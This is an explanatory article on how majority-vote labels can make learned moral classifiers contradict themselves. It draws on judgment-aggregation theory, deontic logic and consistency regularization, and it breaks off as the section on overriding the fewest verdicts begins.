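# Consistency repair in learned moral classifiers, and the majority verdicts it overrides

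## How majority labels make a moral classifier contradict itself

A moral classifier is a machine-learning model that reads a description of an act and returns a moral verdict on it, such as "wrong" or "not wrong". Researchers ask annotators to judge a set of descriptions, then train the model to match their answers as closely as possible. Some classifiers give an overall verdict (Delphi, which learned from a large collection of everyday judgments called the Norm Bank, is probably the best known). Others report which moral considerations a text involves, such as harm or cheating.

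Most moral classifiers need one answer per question, but annotators disagree, so the answer is usually decided by a separate majority vote on each question. This is harmless for unrelated questions, but when questions are logically connected, the majority answers can contradict one another even if every annotator answered consistently. A classifier that learns those answers well will also learn the contradiction, and removing it means overriding most of the annotators on at least one question.

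### From many answers to one label

Annotators often disagree a lot about the moral labels that a majority vote decides. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 annotators had marked for five moral themes, including care, fairness and loyalty. Most tweets had only three or four annotations, and agreement was low to moderate on every theme. Ren and colleagues point out that existing work still mostly merges the answers into a single "ground truth" and treats the disagreement as noise.

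For yes/no questions the merging rule takes one line. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let r₁ to rₘ be the answers of m annotators:

label = 1 if (r₁ + … + rₘ) / m > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a paper on using crowd workers to check explanations of neural networks, counts an exact tie as a no. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol in which language models do the annotating, breaks ties by alphabetical order. An even split between "right" and "wrong" would come out as "right" only because "right" comes first in the alphabet. This can matter with four annotators per item, because they can split two to two.

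Three annotators per item is common. The validation study in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) collected three ratings for each of 229 acts, then took the majority for the moral category and the median for the intensity. In the Moral Choice dataset, as *MoVa* (2025) describes it, three annotators judged whether an action breaks each of ten moral rules, and at least two of them agreed 99.32% of the time. On a strict yes/no question, at least two of three answers always match, so a figure this high is not strong evidence of agreement. The annotators also vote on each rule separately, and nothing in the procedure checks whether an act's ten results are consistent with each other.

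Majority voting still has advantages. The AI-CROWD protocol uses it because it is easy to interpret and needs no training data of its own. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) also identifies settings where, as the amount of data grows without limit, training on merged labels approaches the best possible predictions and training on the raw labels cannot. Statisticians call this convergence "consistency", but it is unrelated to whether the predictions contradict each other.

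### A hundred annotators and three questions

Suppose 100 annotators read about the same act and judge whether it caused harm, whether the person intended the harm, and whether the act was wrong. They all accept the rule that an act is Wrong exactly when Harm and Intent both hold. A rule like this, which forbids certain combinations of verdicts, is called a constraint. This one simplifies real morality, since many people would call a negligent act wrong. The annotators answer as follows.

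| Annotators | Harm | Intent | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | yes | yes | yes |
| 36 | yes | no | no |
| 30 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | no |
| **Share answering yes** | 66% | 60% | 30% |
| **Majority verdict** | yes | yes | no |

Every group of annotators follows the rule that an act is wrong if it was harmful and the harm was intended. Yet the majority verdicts are that the act was harmful, that the harm was intended, and that the act was not wrong, a combination no annotator believes.

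This happens because the two majorities consist of different people. Of the annotators, 66 accept Harm and 60 accept Intent, but only the 30 who accept both can vote for Wrong. Only some patterns of disagreement produce this contradiction. If the 30 people who accept only Intent had rejected everything instead, the shares would be 66%, 30% and 30%, and the verdicts would be yes, no, no, which fits the rule.

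The standard measure of error for a classifier trained on the majority verdicts is cross-entropy. The loss on each question is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labelled answer. Suppose the model puts 95% on each of its answers. If it answers yes, yes, no, matching the labels, its loss is 0.051 on each question, for a total of 0.154. If it answers yes, yes, yes, which obeys the rule, its loss is 0.051 on each of the first two questions and 2.996 on Wrong, where it disagrees with the label, for a total of 3.098. The loss for the consistent answers is about twenty times as large, so training pushes the model towards the contradiction, and a bigger model or a longer training run will only make it contradict itself more reliably.

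A designer can also skip the majority step and train the model on the vote shares. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) describe this as the "soft label" alternative to the more common hard label in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, a paper on collective control of machine learning. With soft labels, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the shares, which are 0.66 for Harm, 0.60 for Intent and 0.30 for both. These shares are consistent, because if 66% of people accept Harm and 60% accept Intent, the share who accept both can be anything from 26% to 60%. But somebody eventually needs a verdict, and cutting each probability at 0.5 gives yes, yes, no again. Soft labels therefore postpone the contradiction, but they preserve the information about how people voted until then.

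A designer who trains one model on the raw, conflicting answers is still using a voting rule, even if nobody chose it deliberately. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) examine the reward models that developers use to score chatbot responses. Under idealized conditions, fitting such a model to conflicting comparisons ranks the responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that favours options likely to beat a randomly chosen rival. Taking the majority on each comparison first, as many developers do, amounts to a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts pairwise wins.

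### The same problem in the courtroom

Legal scholars noticed that majority votes can produce incoherent rulings well before anyone trained a moral classifier. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) imagined three judges with different theories of free speech, ruling on bans on false advertising, on leaflets in public places and on corporate spending in referendums. By majority, the court allows the first ban and strikes down the other two. Kornhauser and Sager argued that such a court is consistent in a narrow sense, because the same judges would decide the same case the same way again. But the court may still be incoherent, because there may be no unified set of principles behind its three rulings, even though each judge can derive her own three rulings from one.

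The best-known version is a contract case. A defendant is liable exactly when there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no contract, and the third finds both. Two of the three find a contract and two find a breach, but two reject liability. The hundred annotators are split equally among these three positions, except for four who reject everything. The court reaches one outcome if it votes on the issues and the opposite outcome if it votes on the case as a whole. Kornhauser and Sager recall in *The Many as One* (2004) that they had named this the doctrinal paradox in earlier work. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to Guilbaud in 1952 and Vacca in 1922.

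The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that the problem does not depend on law. The broader version is called the "discursive dilemma", a name that *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) credits to a work of his from 2001. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a workplace example that is more extreme than the contract case. Three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these reasons, so every reason has a two-to-one majority, but no one supports buying the device. A moral classifier that derives its verdict from a long list of majority-approved reasons could, in the same way, reach a verdict that no annotator shares.

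Groups often avoid the problem by talking. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, remarks that outside the courts people seem to prefer discussing a matter until they reach some consensus, fair or not. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, wanted judges who face the paradox to discuss it openly and hold a "metavote" on which method should decide the case. Annotators usually work alone and get no such vote, so when the contradiction appears in the data, only the designer is left to resolve it.

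Kornhauser and Sager treat this kind of contradiction as a defect in judgments but not in preferences. In their example, three friends are choosing a restaurant. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food, so she votes for it. Lisa votes for the rib place because she prefers the food there. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but votes for the bistro because it is closer. The rib place wins if they vote on the reasons, but the bistro wins if they vote on the restaurants. This doesn't matter, because these are only preferences and the friends can count them. Judgments are different because someone making a judgment claims to be correct, and other people can dispute that.

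Similarly, if a classifier is only meant to forecast how most people would answer each question separately, then yes, yes, no is an accurate forecast and needs no repair. But if someone treats the outputs as verdicts about the act, at least one of the three must be false, given the rule that everybody accepts.

### Why a better voting rule does not fix it

One might suspect that majority voting is just a crude rule and that a cleverer one would avoid the mess. List and Pettit proved that no rule of the same general kind can. They impose three conditions on the rule:

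- It must work for any combination of people, provided each of them is consistent (universal domain).
- It must ignore who cast which vote (anonymity).
- It must treat all statements alike, so that if two statements get the same votes, the group accepts both or rejects both (systematicity).

The group's answers must also meet the standard that each person's answers already meet. The group must take a side on every question, never accept both a statement and its denial, and accept whatever follows from the statements it has accepted. The theorem is that no rule satisfies all these conditions, for any group of two or more people, once the questions include two separate statements, their conjunction and the denial of that conjunction.

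Anonymity and systematicity together require a group to treat equally supported statements alike, so the group cannot always take a side on everything without contradicting itself. Suppose one person accepts both Harm and Intent, one accepts only Harm and one accepts only Intent. "Harm", "Intent" and "not both" each have two supporters, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction. So is rejecting them, because the group must take a side on everything and would therefore accept "no Harm", "no Intent" and "both". The same problem arises in larger odd groups, because adding people in pairs, one who accepts both Harm and Intent and one who accepts neither, keeps the three counts equal. In an even group, half can accept Harm and half deny it, and equal treatment then forces the group to accept both sides or neither.

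Requiring a larger majority does not help either. Suppose a label needs the support of two-thirds of the 100 annotators. Harm falls just short with 66 votes, and "no Harm" has only 34. Neither Intent nor its denial reaches two-thirds. Only "not Wrong" does, with 70. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the labels for Harm and Intent, so a classifier that has to predict them has nothing to learn from.

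At least one of the conditions has to be relaxed, and one option List and Pettit consider is to rely on people disagreeing in a more orderly way. If the annotators can be lined up so that, on every question, all the yes answers sit to one side of all the no answers, then majority voting is consistent for any odd number of people, because the person in the middle sides with the majority on every question and that person is consistent. The hundred annotators can't be lined up this way, because the Harm-only group and the Intent-only group would each have to stand next to the people who accept everything, on the same side of them. Since a designer can't control how people disagree, the main practical option is to drop systematicity and let some questions count differently from others, as rules for choosing the losing verdict tend to do.

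### Three sources of contradiction

A classifier can contradict itself for reasons unrelated to the theorem, and those contradictions need different treatment. The drastic treatment is an override, which is a final verdict that differs from the majority verdict on the same question.

The majority labels in the table above conflict with each other. The annotators made no mistakes, and the model reproduced its labels accurately. Any consistent set of verdicts must differ from yes, yes, no in at least one place, so a repair must override at least one majority.

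Annotators can also be inconsistent. List and Pettit assume consistent people and admit that this will not often hold in practice, but their theorem survives because inconsistent people only make the problem worse. Imagine that 60 of the 100 annotators accept both Harm and Intent and the other 40 reject everything, but 15 of the 60 carelessly answer no on Wrong. Harm and Intent each get 60 yes answers and Wrong gets 45, so the majority verdicts are again yes, yes, no. The designer can ask the 15 people what they meant. If they meant to say yes, Wrong rises to 60 and the contradiction disappears. The final verdict then follows the majority of the corrected answers instead of overriding it. A designer who corrects the answers without asking can't be sure which ones to change, because the slip could just as well have been on Harm or Intent.

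These two cases have identical majority verdicts. Telling them apart requires each annotator's answers to all three questions, and a dataset that contains only merged labels doesn't include them. Even full records may not be enough when a constraint links verdicts on two different texts, because there may be no annotator who judged both. In the tweet corpus that Ren and colleagues used, the average annotator labelled about a seventh of the tweets, and some groups of annotators had no tweets in common.

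Finally, the model can make mistakes even when the labels are consistent. The labels might be yes, yes, yes while the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Errors of this size are common. When Ren and colleagues tested a standard fine-tuned language model against individual annotators' answers, its average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, here out of 100) was 62.6. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a model that gives one answer per tweet cannot match annotators who disagree. But a version that learned each annotator's habits still reached only 72.8. More data or better training can fix errors like these. Pushing the model towards consistency can also fix them without overriding any majority, because it moves the outputs towards labels that were already consistent.

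A repair tool must override majority verdicts only when the labels themselves conflict. But it does not distinguish conflicting labels from a model's mistakes, so the same tool that corrects those mistakes will also flip majority verdicts whenever the labels conflict.

### Where a repair can act

Bachmann and colleagues treat labelling, the choice of training objective and the system's behaviour at runtime as separate points where people could have a say over a machine-learning system. A consistency repair can enter at any of them. The designer can edit the labels before training, for instance by changing Wrong to yes. The designer can leave the trained model alone and adjust its outputs when a user asks for a verdict. Or the designer can keep the conflicting labels and change what the training process optimizes, which is known as consistency regularization. Its general form is

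total loss = task loss + λ × consistency penalty.

The task loss measures how far the outputs are from the labels, typically with the cross-entropy from earlier. The consistency penalty is zero when the outputs satisfy the constraint and grows as they break it. The designer sets the weight λ (lambda) to zero or higher. When λ is zero, the model just learns its labels.

Adding penalties to a loss is routine. Ren and colleagues, for example, added one that kept the average of their annotators' estimated biases near zero. That penalty has nothing to do with logic, but their loss has the same two parts as one that penalizes contradictions, a term for fitting the data and a term for something the designers want regardless of the data.

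The size of λ determines whether an override happens. For the earlier model that puts 95% on each answer, the contradictory answer has a task loss of 0.154, and flipping one verdict raises the task loss to 3.098. For simplicity, let the penalty be 1 when the three verdicts break the rule and 0 when they do not. (Real penalties are smoother, so that gradient descent can reduce them.) If λ is below the difference between the two losses, 2.944, the contradictory answer still has the lowest total loss and the model keeps it. If λ is above 2.944, flipping a verdict gives a lower total loss.

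Changing Harm to no, Intent to no, or Wrong to yes would restore the rule. Each change adds exactly 3.098 to the task loss, because the labels are 1 or 0 whether 51 annotators agreed or 99. The task loss therefore gives no reason to prefer one override to another. The vote counts could have given one, but the majority step discarded them. The choice then depends on the precise form of the penalty, which the designer wrote.

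## Writing the rules that define a contradiction

Before a designer can penalize a contradiction, someone has to write down what counts as one. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) does this with rules of the form L → R, meaning "if L, then R", where L and R are statements about a model's answers. It also writes human labels as rules, with an empty condition so that the labeled answer is required whatever else holds. For the hundred annotators, the list would contain the majority verdicts on Harm, Intent and Wrong, plus the rule that connects them. No set of answers satisfies all four, and the notation doesn't show that three of them came from votes and the fourth from the designer.

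### Six kinds of rule

The table gives six kinds of rule that a designer might write for a moral classifier. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ↔ means "exactly when". O(A) means that A is obligatory and P(A) that A is permitted.

| Kind of rule | Formula | A combination that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict for paraphrases | Wrong(x) ↔ Wrong(x′), where x′ rewords x | Taking a bike without asking is wrong, but taking a bike without permission is not |
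| A statement and its negation | NotWrong(x) ↔ ¬Wrong(x) | Yes to "Is it wrong to read her diary?" and yes to "Is it not wrong to read her diary?" |
| Obligatory implies permitted | O(A) → P(A) | You must report the theft, but you may not report it |
| Like cases alike | Alike(x, y) → (Wrong(x) ↔ Wrong(y)) | Cheating in an exam is wrong for Anna but not for Ben |
| Transitive comparisons | Worse(a, b) ∧ Worse(b, c) → Worse(a, c) | Assault is worse than theft and theft is worse than lying, but assault is not worse than lying |
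| A conclusion fixed by its reasons | Wrong ↔ (Harm ∧ Intent) | The act was harmful and intended, but not wrong |

A classifier with one output per act satisfies the negation rule automatically, because it gives "wrong" some probability and "not wrong" the rest. The rule starts to matter when people can question a model in their own words. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) cite experiments in which language models contradicted themselves on reworded factual questions and failed to tell a statement from its negation, and another in which models gave different answers to equivalent moral questions.

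Majority labels can break the transitivity rule even when every annotator obeys it. Suppose three annotators rank a lie, a theft and a broken promise from worst to least bad. One ranks them lie, theft, promise; another ranks them theft, promise, lie; and the third ranks them promise, lie, theft. By two votes to one, the lie is worse than the theft, the theft is worse than the broken promise, and the broken promise is worse than the lie. A designer who insists on transitivity has to override one of these majorities.

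### How much morality each rule contains

The formulas require very different commitments, even though they look alike. One way to sort them is to ask whether someone who understands the words could still reject the rule.

Nobody can sensibly reject the negation rule. A person who answers yes to both "wrong" and "not wrong" has misread a question or changed their mind. The paraphrase rule is just as safe if the two texts mean the same thing, but somebody has to decide that they do. "He lied to his dying mother" and "He told his dying mother something comforting" could describe the same event, but many people would judge them differently. A designer who pairs them as paraphrases has decided that the difference in wording is morally irrelevant.

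"Obligatory implies permitted" also looks like a matter of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* entry says that both this principle and the principle that an act is permitted exactly when it is not forbidden seem to be conceptual truths. Together they imply the principle of deontic consistency, O(A) → ¬O(¬A), which means that the same act cannot be both obligatory and forbidden. Some philosophers hold views that cast doubt on it.

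"Like cases alike" is very widely accepted, mostly because it is nearly empty. Philosophers call the underlying idea supervenience: there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) entry notes, philosophers who disagree about a great deal else typically share it. But any two different descriptions differ in some non-moral way, so supervenience alone never forces a classifier to give them the same verdict. To get a usable constraint, the designer has to list the differences that do not count. Anna's name should be on that list. Whether the victim is the agent's own child or a stranger is much more controversial, and each entry is a moral claim. (Tests that swap a person's identity and leave everything else alone rely on such a list.)

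Transitivity can also be disputed. Someone might hold that the considerations that matter depend on which two acts are being compared. On that view, act A could be worse than B, and B worse than C, without A being worse than C.

The last row of the table contains two moral claims. One is that intentional harm is always wrong, which a surgeon or a boxer might dispute. The other is that nothing else is wrong, not even negligence. People can understand both claims and still reject them. All hundred annotators accepted this rule by stipulation in the example. A real designer would have to ask annotators whether they accept it, or borrow a list such as the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality and hope that they agree with it.

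### When every option is wrong

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the fight, but his mother lived with him and he was her one consolation. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators say that leaving her would be wrong, and 60 say that staying out of the fight would be wrong. At least 20 people must have given both answers. If the designer has written a rule that some option is always permitted, their answers count as a contradiction. But they may believe that the student faces a moral dilemma in which two requirements conflict, neither overrides the other, and he does something wrong whichever he chooses.

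It is surprisingly hard to find a contradiction in that belief. Let A be staying and B be fighting. The 20 people hold O(A) and O(B), and they know that he can't do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these claims are not inconsistent as they stand, because the contradictory of O(A) is ¬O(A), and nobody has asserted that. A contradiction appears only after adding further principles, and there are two well-known ways to do it:

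- Assume that if an obligatory act necessarily brings something with it, that thing is obligatory too. Fighting necessarily brings not staying, so O(B) gives O(¬A). The student is then both obliged to stay and obliged not to, which breaks deontic consistency.
- Assume that if he ought to do A and ought to do B, he ought to do both. This is the agglomeration principle. Assume also that "ought" implies "can". He can't do both, so it is false that he ought to do both, and agglomeration has just said that he ought.

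Bernard Williams accepted that "ought" implies "can" and gave up agglomeration. He argued that a person in such a conflict doesn't think he ought to do both things: "What he thinks is that he ought to do each of them" (quoted in Beirlaen, 2011, *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*). Beirlaen agrees about the conflict but thinks giving up agglomeration goes too far. Suppose Smith ought to serve in the army or do alternative service, and ought not to serve in the army. Everyone would conclude that he ought to do alternative service, but standard deontic logic (the logic of obligation) needs agglomeration to reach that conclusion. Beirlaen proposes combining two obligations only when the person can fulfil both, which keeps the inference about Smith and blocks the one about Sartre's student.

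This answers only one of the arguments. Defenders of dilemmas commonly answer the other by denying that if an act is obligatory, whatever it brings with it is obligatory too.

Ruth Barcan Marcus offered another defence of moral dilemmas, based on what makes rules consistent. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance. For example, a defence lawyer must keep a client's secrets and must be candid with the court. These duties clash when the client commits perjury, but they are consistent by Marcus's definition because there is a possible world where clients never commit perjury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fairly objects that this doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied. Marcus's definition still gives a designer a reason not to treat "keep secrets" and "be candid" as contradictory rules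 just because they conflict in one case.

Others reject dilemmas altogether. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, argues that an adequate moral theory must exclude them. Those who deny that dilemmas exist usually say that when two requirements are equally strong, the person must satisfy one of them, and either will do. On this view, the student may choose either option and would do wrong only by abandoning both causes. Some annotators who answered "wrong" twice may have meant only that the choice is agonizing. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) grants that some decisions are bad enough to damage anyone who makes them, but treats the existence of dilemmas as a separate question.

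The designer's choice of principle determines which answers count as violations. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. Suppose the annotators call all three options wrong. These labels satisfy deontic consistency because they don't make any single act both obligatory and forbidden, even if we assume that whatever an obligatory act brings with it is also obligatory. Agglomeration, however, combines the three prohibitions into an obligation to do none of the three. If "ought" implies "can", she can't have that obligation, because she has no fourth option. Whether the labels are contradictory therefore depends on agglomeration, which philosophers have argued about since the 1960s.

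The objection applies even to the rule that "obligatory implies permitted". *Moral Dilemmas*, a reference article on Encyclopedia.com, considers a definition on which an act is not permitted if it violates a requirement that nothing overrides. Under that definition, neither option in a genuine dilemma is permitted, although each is obligatory. So this rule belongs with the contested principles unless the designer has defined "permitted". The objection doesn't affect the rules for paraphrases and negations.

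### Exceptions that defeat a rule

Suppose a designer writes the rule Kill(x) → Wrong(x). Annotators agree that killing a bear is wrong, but say that killing a bear to save a child is not. In ordinary logic, adding a detail never removes a conclusion. Killing a bear to save a child is still killing, so it is wrong under the rule, and the classifier has to contradict either the rule or the annotators.

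The obvious fix is to add an exception to the rule: Kill(x) ∧ ¬SavesLife(x) → Wrong(x). Killing the bear that threatens the child then no longer triggers the rule. But the exception also covers someone who saves a life by shooting the only two bears in the valley when a shout would have scared them off, so it needs an exception of its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* entry says exceptions to exceptions are "not unusual".

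Everyday rules have the same problem. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied when people think it is fine to jump a queue. They kept answers from 301 participants about 25 scenarios set in a deli, an airport and a queue for a bathroom. In one scenario, a customer who is already eating soup drops his spoon and needs another. Awad and colleagues expect that most people would let him go to the front, and would do the same for someone who wants a glass of tap water, but not for someone who wants a soda, even if the soda causes no more delay than the water. An exception for short delays would therefore wrongly let the soda customer jump the queue. They expect fixed rules to fail on unusual cases, and models that learn from examples to fail when an exception looks very different from anything in the training data.

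Moral particularists think this problem has no general solution. The best-known particularist, Jonathan Dancy, holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another, a view called holism about reasons. Humour usually counts in favour of making a remark, but at a funeral it might count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* entry calls moral principles "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need.

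Generalists reply that everyday principles only need to be made more precise. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, gives self-defence as an exception that people already build into the rule against hurting others. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, goes further and proposes that if an act makes a non-rational being suffer, that always counts against it.

Crisp's principle seems right to many people, but it wouldn't justify the designer's rule. The bear's suffering can count against shooting it while the child's life counts for more, so the act is not wrong overall. A principle about what counts against an act constrains a classifier that outputs separate moral considerations, but doesn't determine the verdict of one that outputs only "wrong" or "not wrong". W. D. Ross took a similar position in 1930. He thought there were general duties, such as gratitude, but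 didn't think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do when several apply.

Particularism therefore casts doubt on rules that go directly from a description to a verdict, but not on most of the others. Holism doesn't imply that the same act can be both wrong and not wrong, or that two cases can differ morally without differing in any other way. A designer who takes holism seriously could still use the rules about negation and paraphrase, and either drop "intentional harm is always wrong" or treat it as a rule of thumb that the model may break.

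### Counting violations

Once the rules exist, the designer can count how often a model breaks them. Li and colleagues defined two rates:

global violation rate = cases where the model breaks a rule / all cases

conditional violation rate = cases where the model breaks a rule / cases where the condition of a rule holds.

The difference matters because an if–then rule is trivially true when its "if" part is false. Suppose a model judges 1,000 acts under the rule that intentional harm is wrong. It marks 100 of them as intentional harm and calls 20 of those "not wrong". The global rate is 2% and the conditional rate is 20%. Suppose that after retraining, the model marks only 10 acts as intentional harm and calls 2 of those "not wrong". The global rate falls tenfold, to 0.2%, because the model triggers the rule less often. The conditional rate is still 20%, so the model is no better at following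 the rule.

Li and colleagues measured both rates on a task with no moral content, where a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Under their symmetry rule, if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. They tested BERT, a language model that was near the state of the art in 2019, on 100,000 pairs of sentences. It broke the symmetry rule on 18.1% of all pairs (the global rate) and on 59.6% of the pairs where it had found a contradiction in at least one direction (the conditional rate). For a set of transitivity rules, the rates were 4.5% and 14.8%. Training on all the labels instead of 5% of them lowered the global rate for symmetry from 25.3% to 18.1%, but left the conditional rate for transitivity at 14.8%.

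Even the conditional rate depends on which rules go into it. Under one of the transitivity rules, if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z. Li and colleagues report that a BERT model that scored about 90% on a standard test broke this rule in about 46% of the cases where it applied. The 14.8% figure pools that rule with three others, so a designer could make a model look more consistent by adding rules it rarely breaks.

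Neither rate measures whether the rule is right. Take 50 descriptions of someone killing an animal, 10 of which save a person's life, and suppose the annotators call only the other 40 wrong. A model that agrees with them every time breaks Kill(x) → Wrong(x) in 20% of cases, while a model that calls all 50 wrong gets a perfect score of zero. A designer can catch this before training by running the same count on the majority labels. If the labels break a rule, either the rule is too crude or the majorities conflict.

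### When the answers need translating

Contradictions between yes/no outputs can be counted mechanically, but somebody has to translate free-form answers into logic first. Nokhiz and colleagues did this for answers from three fairly small language models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2). They wrote four scenarios, including one where a person lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. For each scenario, they wrote three queries in the spirit of each of three ethical schools: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on overall well-being; and virtue ethics, which looks at the character of the person acting. The queries never named the school.

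This gave 36 prompts and 108 answers across the three models. Human annotators and agents running on Google's Gemini models together translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible or obligatory. Each set of three answers makes three pairs, and Nokhiz and colleagues reported the share of pairs that conflicted for each model, scenario and school.

They found contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from the dementia scenario under deontology, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Adding up all their results gives 19 conflicting pairs out of 108, or about 18%. In 24 of the 36 combinations of model, scenario and school, there were no conflicts at all. (The overall averages they print for utilitarianism and virtue ethics, 22% and about 14%, are also higher than their own results imply, which is 19% and 8%.)

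The three queries were not really paraphrases either. One of the dementia queries describes lying to the mother as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, and another describes telling her the truth as putting a rule above her welfare. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to opposite acts, so a model could answer yes to one and no to the other without contradicting itself.

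The translation matters even more, as the worked examples show. In the dementia scenario, Llama wrote in one answer that moral correctness "depends on" motivations and consequences, and in another that it "depends on" weighing honesty against harm. The translation turned both into "exactly when". From this, Nokhiz and colleagues derived that a fact about motives is equivalent to an obligation to weigh things up, and counted the mismatch as an inconsistency. That equivalence may be odd to believe, but it isn't a contradiction, because both statements can be true at once. In a scenario about dismissing an employee, the translation rendered "depends on" as a looser relation that would not have produced the equivalence.

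The library scenario is a choice between spending limited funds on busy branches and spreading them evenly. Llama's answer was that spreading the funds is "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", which was translated as obligatory. Another answer was that favouring the busy branches might be justifiable. If "morally correct" means permitted, the two answers are compatible. Even if it means obligatory, they conflict only given the further premise that the library can't do both. That premise is reasonable given the scenario, but it is not among the printed formulas.

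In the employee scenario, one answer was that dismissal might be the only correct option at a company that values strict adherence to its policies. Another was that the manager must explore alternatives first. These conflict only if following the policy rules out exploring alternatives, and the printed formulas again omit that premise. A manager could look for alternatives, find none and then dismiss the employee.

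So none of the three worked contradictions follows from the formulas alone. Llama's emphasis does shift with the framing of the question, which is a weakness in a source of moral advice but not a contradiction. If the other flagged pairs are like these three, the true number of contradictions could be well below 19. Two people could check this by translating the same answers independently and comparing which pairs they flag. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that translation can lose nuance when answers are ambiguous or hedged, and most of these answers are both.

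They also acknowledge that comparing answers in pairs can miss subtler kinds of incoherence. For example, the majority verdicts of the hundred annotators are "harmful", "intended" and "not wrong". Any two of these are compatible. The contradiction appears only when all three are checked against the rule together, so a pairwise count would record no violations.

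## Choosing which majority verdict gives way

The hundred annotators' majority verdicts, "harmful", "intended" and "not wrong", are inconsistent under the rule that connects them, but the rule doesn't determine which verdict should be overridden. Judgment aggregation, the study of how to combine people's answers to connected questions, offers several procedures for choosing. A designer can run any of them before training if the votes have been kept.

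An exception can sometimes settle a conflict without overriding anyone. In *Finding Common Ground for Incoherent Horn Expressions*, Ozaki, Rehman and colleagues (2022) imagine a police robot that sees a child smoking where smoking is forbidden. One stakeholder wants it to call the police about any illegal activity. Another wants it to call the parents if a child is responsible, and the two agree that it shouldn't do both. Their algorithm narrows the first rule to adults, so each stakeholder keeps at least part of what they asked for. This doesn't work when two rules give incompatible instructions for exactly the same situation, and majority verdicts on a single act conflict in the same way. "Harmful", "intended" and "not wrong" have no conditions to narrow. An exception could only be added to the rule that connects them, and all hundred annotators accept that rule as it stands.

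That leaves four consistent sets of verdicts. The table compares them with the inconsistent set of majority verdicts. Its last column shows how many of the annotators' 300 individual answers disagree with each set.

| Harm, Intent, Wrong | Majority verdicts overridden | Disagreements with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no (contradictory) | none | 34 + 40 + 30 = 104 |
| yes, no, no | Intent | 34 + 60 + 30 = 124 |
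| no, yes, no | Harm | 66 + 40 + 30 = 136 |
| yes, yes, yes | Wrong | 34 + 40 + 70 = 144 |
| no, no, no | Harm and Intent | 66 + 60 + 30 = 156 |

The majority set has the fewest disagreements because it matches the larger group on every question. Reversing a verdict increases the number of disagreements by that verdict's margin, the votes for it minus the votes against it. The margins are 20 for Intent, 32 for Harm and 40 for "not wrong".

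### Reasons first or outcome first

The premise-based procedure keeps the majority verdicts on the reasons and derives the conclusion from them. Harm and Intent both stand, so the act is wrong. The procedure does not use the votes on Wrong, so the designer could have saved money by not asking that question.

The argument for building a classifier this way is that reasons matter more than a bare verdict. Slavkovik notes that a court has to justify its decision as well as reach it. Such a classifier can explain that the act was wrong because it was harmful and the harm was intended, and a majority supports each part. The objection is that 70 of the 100 annotators said the act was not wrong, and only 30 accept the whole explanation.

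The procedure also requires someone to sort the questions into reasons and conclusions, and Slavkovik points out that this is not always possible. If two paraphrases get different verdicts, neither verdict is a reason for the other. The three annotators' majority verdicts, which rank a lie, a theft and a broken promise in a circle, can't be sorted this way either.

The conclusion-based procedure instead keeps the verdict "not wrong", which has the largest majority of the three. This makes sense if the outcome matters more than the reasons, for example when the classifier decides whose posts a website removes. But the verdict on either Harm or Intent then has to give way, and the vote on Wrong can't determine which.

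Slavkovik thinks an incomplete answer like this may be enough in law but not for aggregation problems in general. She also describes a way to complete it, which is to fix the conclusion first and then choose the remaining verdicts that are closest to the annotators' answers. With the three judges in the contract case, this produces a tie between "no contract" and "no breach". With the hundred annotators, the three options produce 124, 136 and 156 disagreements, and Intent gives way because overturning it produces the fewest.

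### Overriding the fewest verdicts

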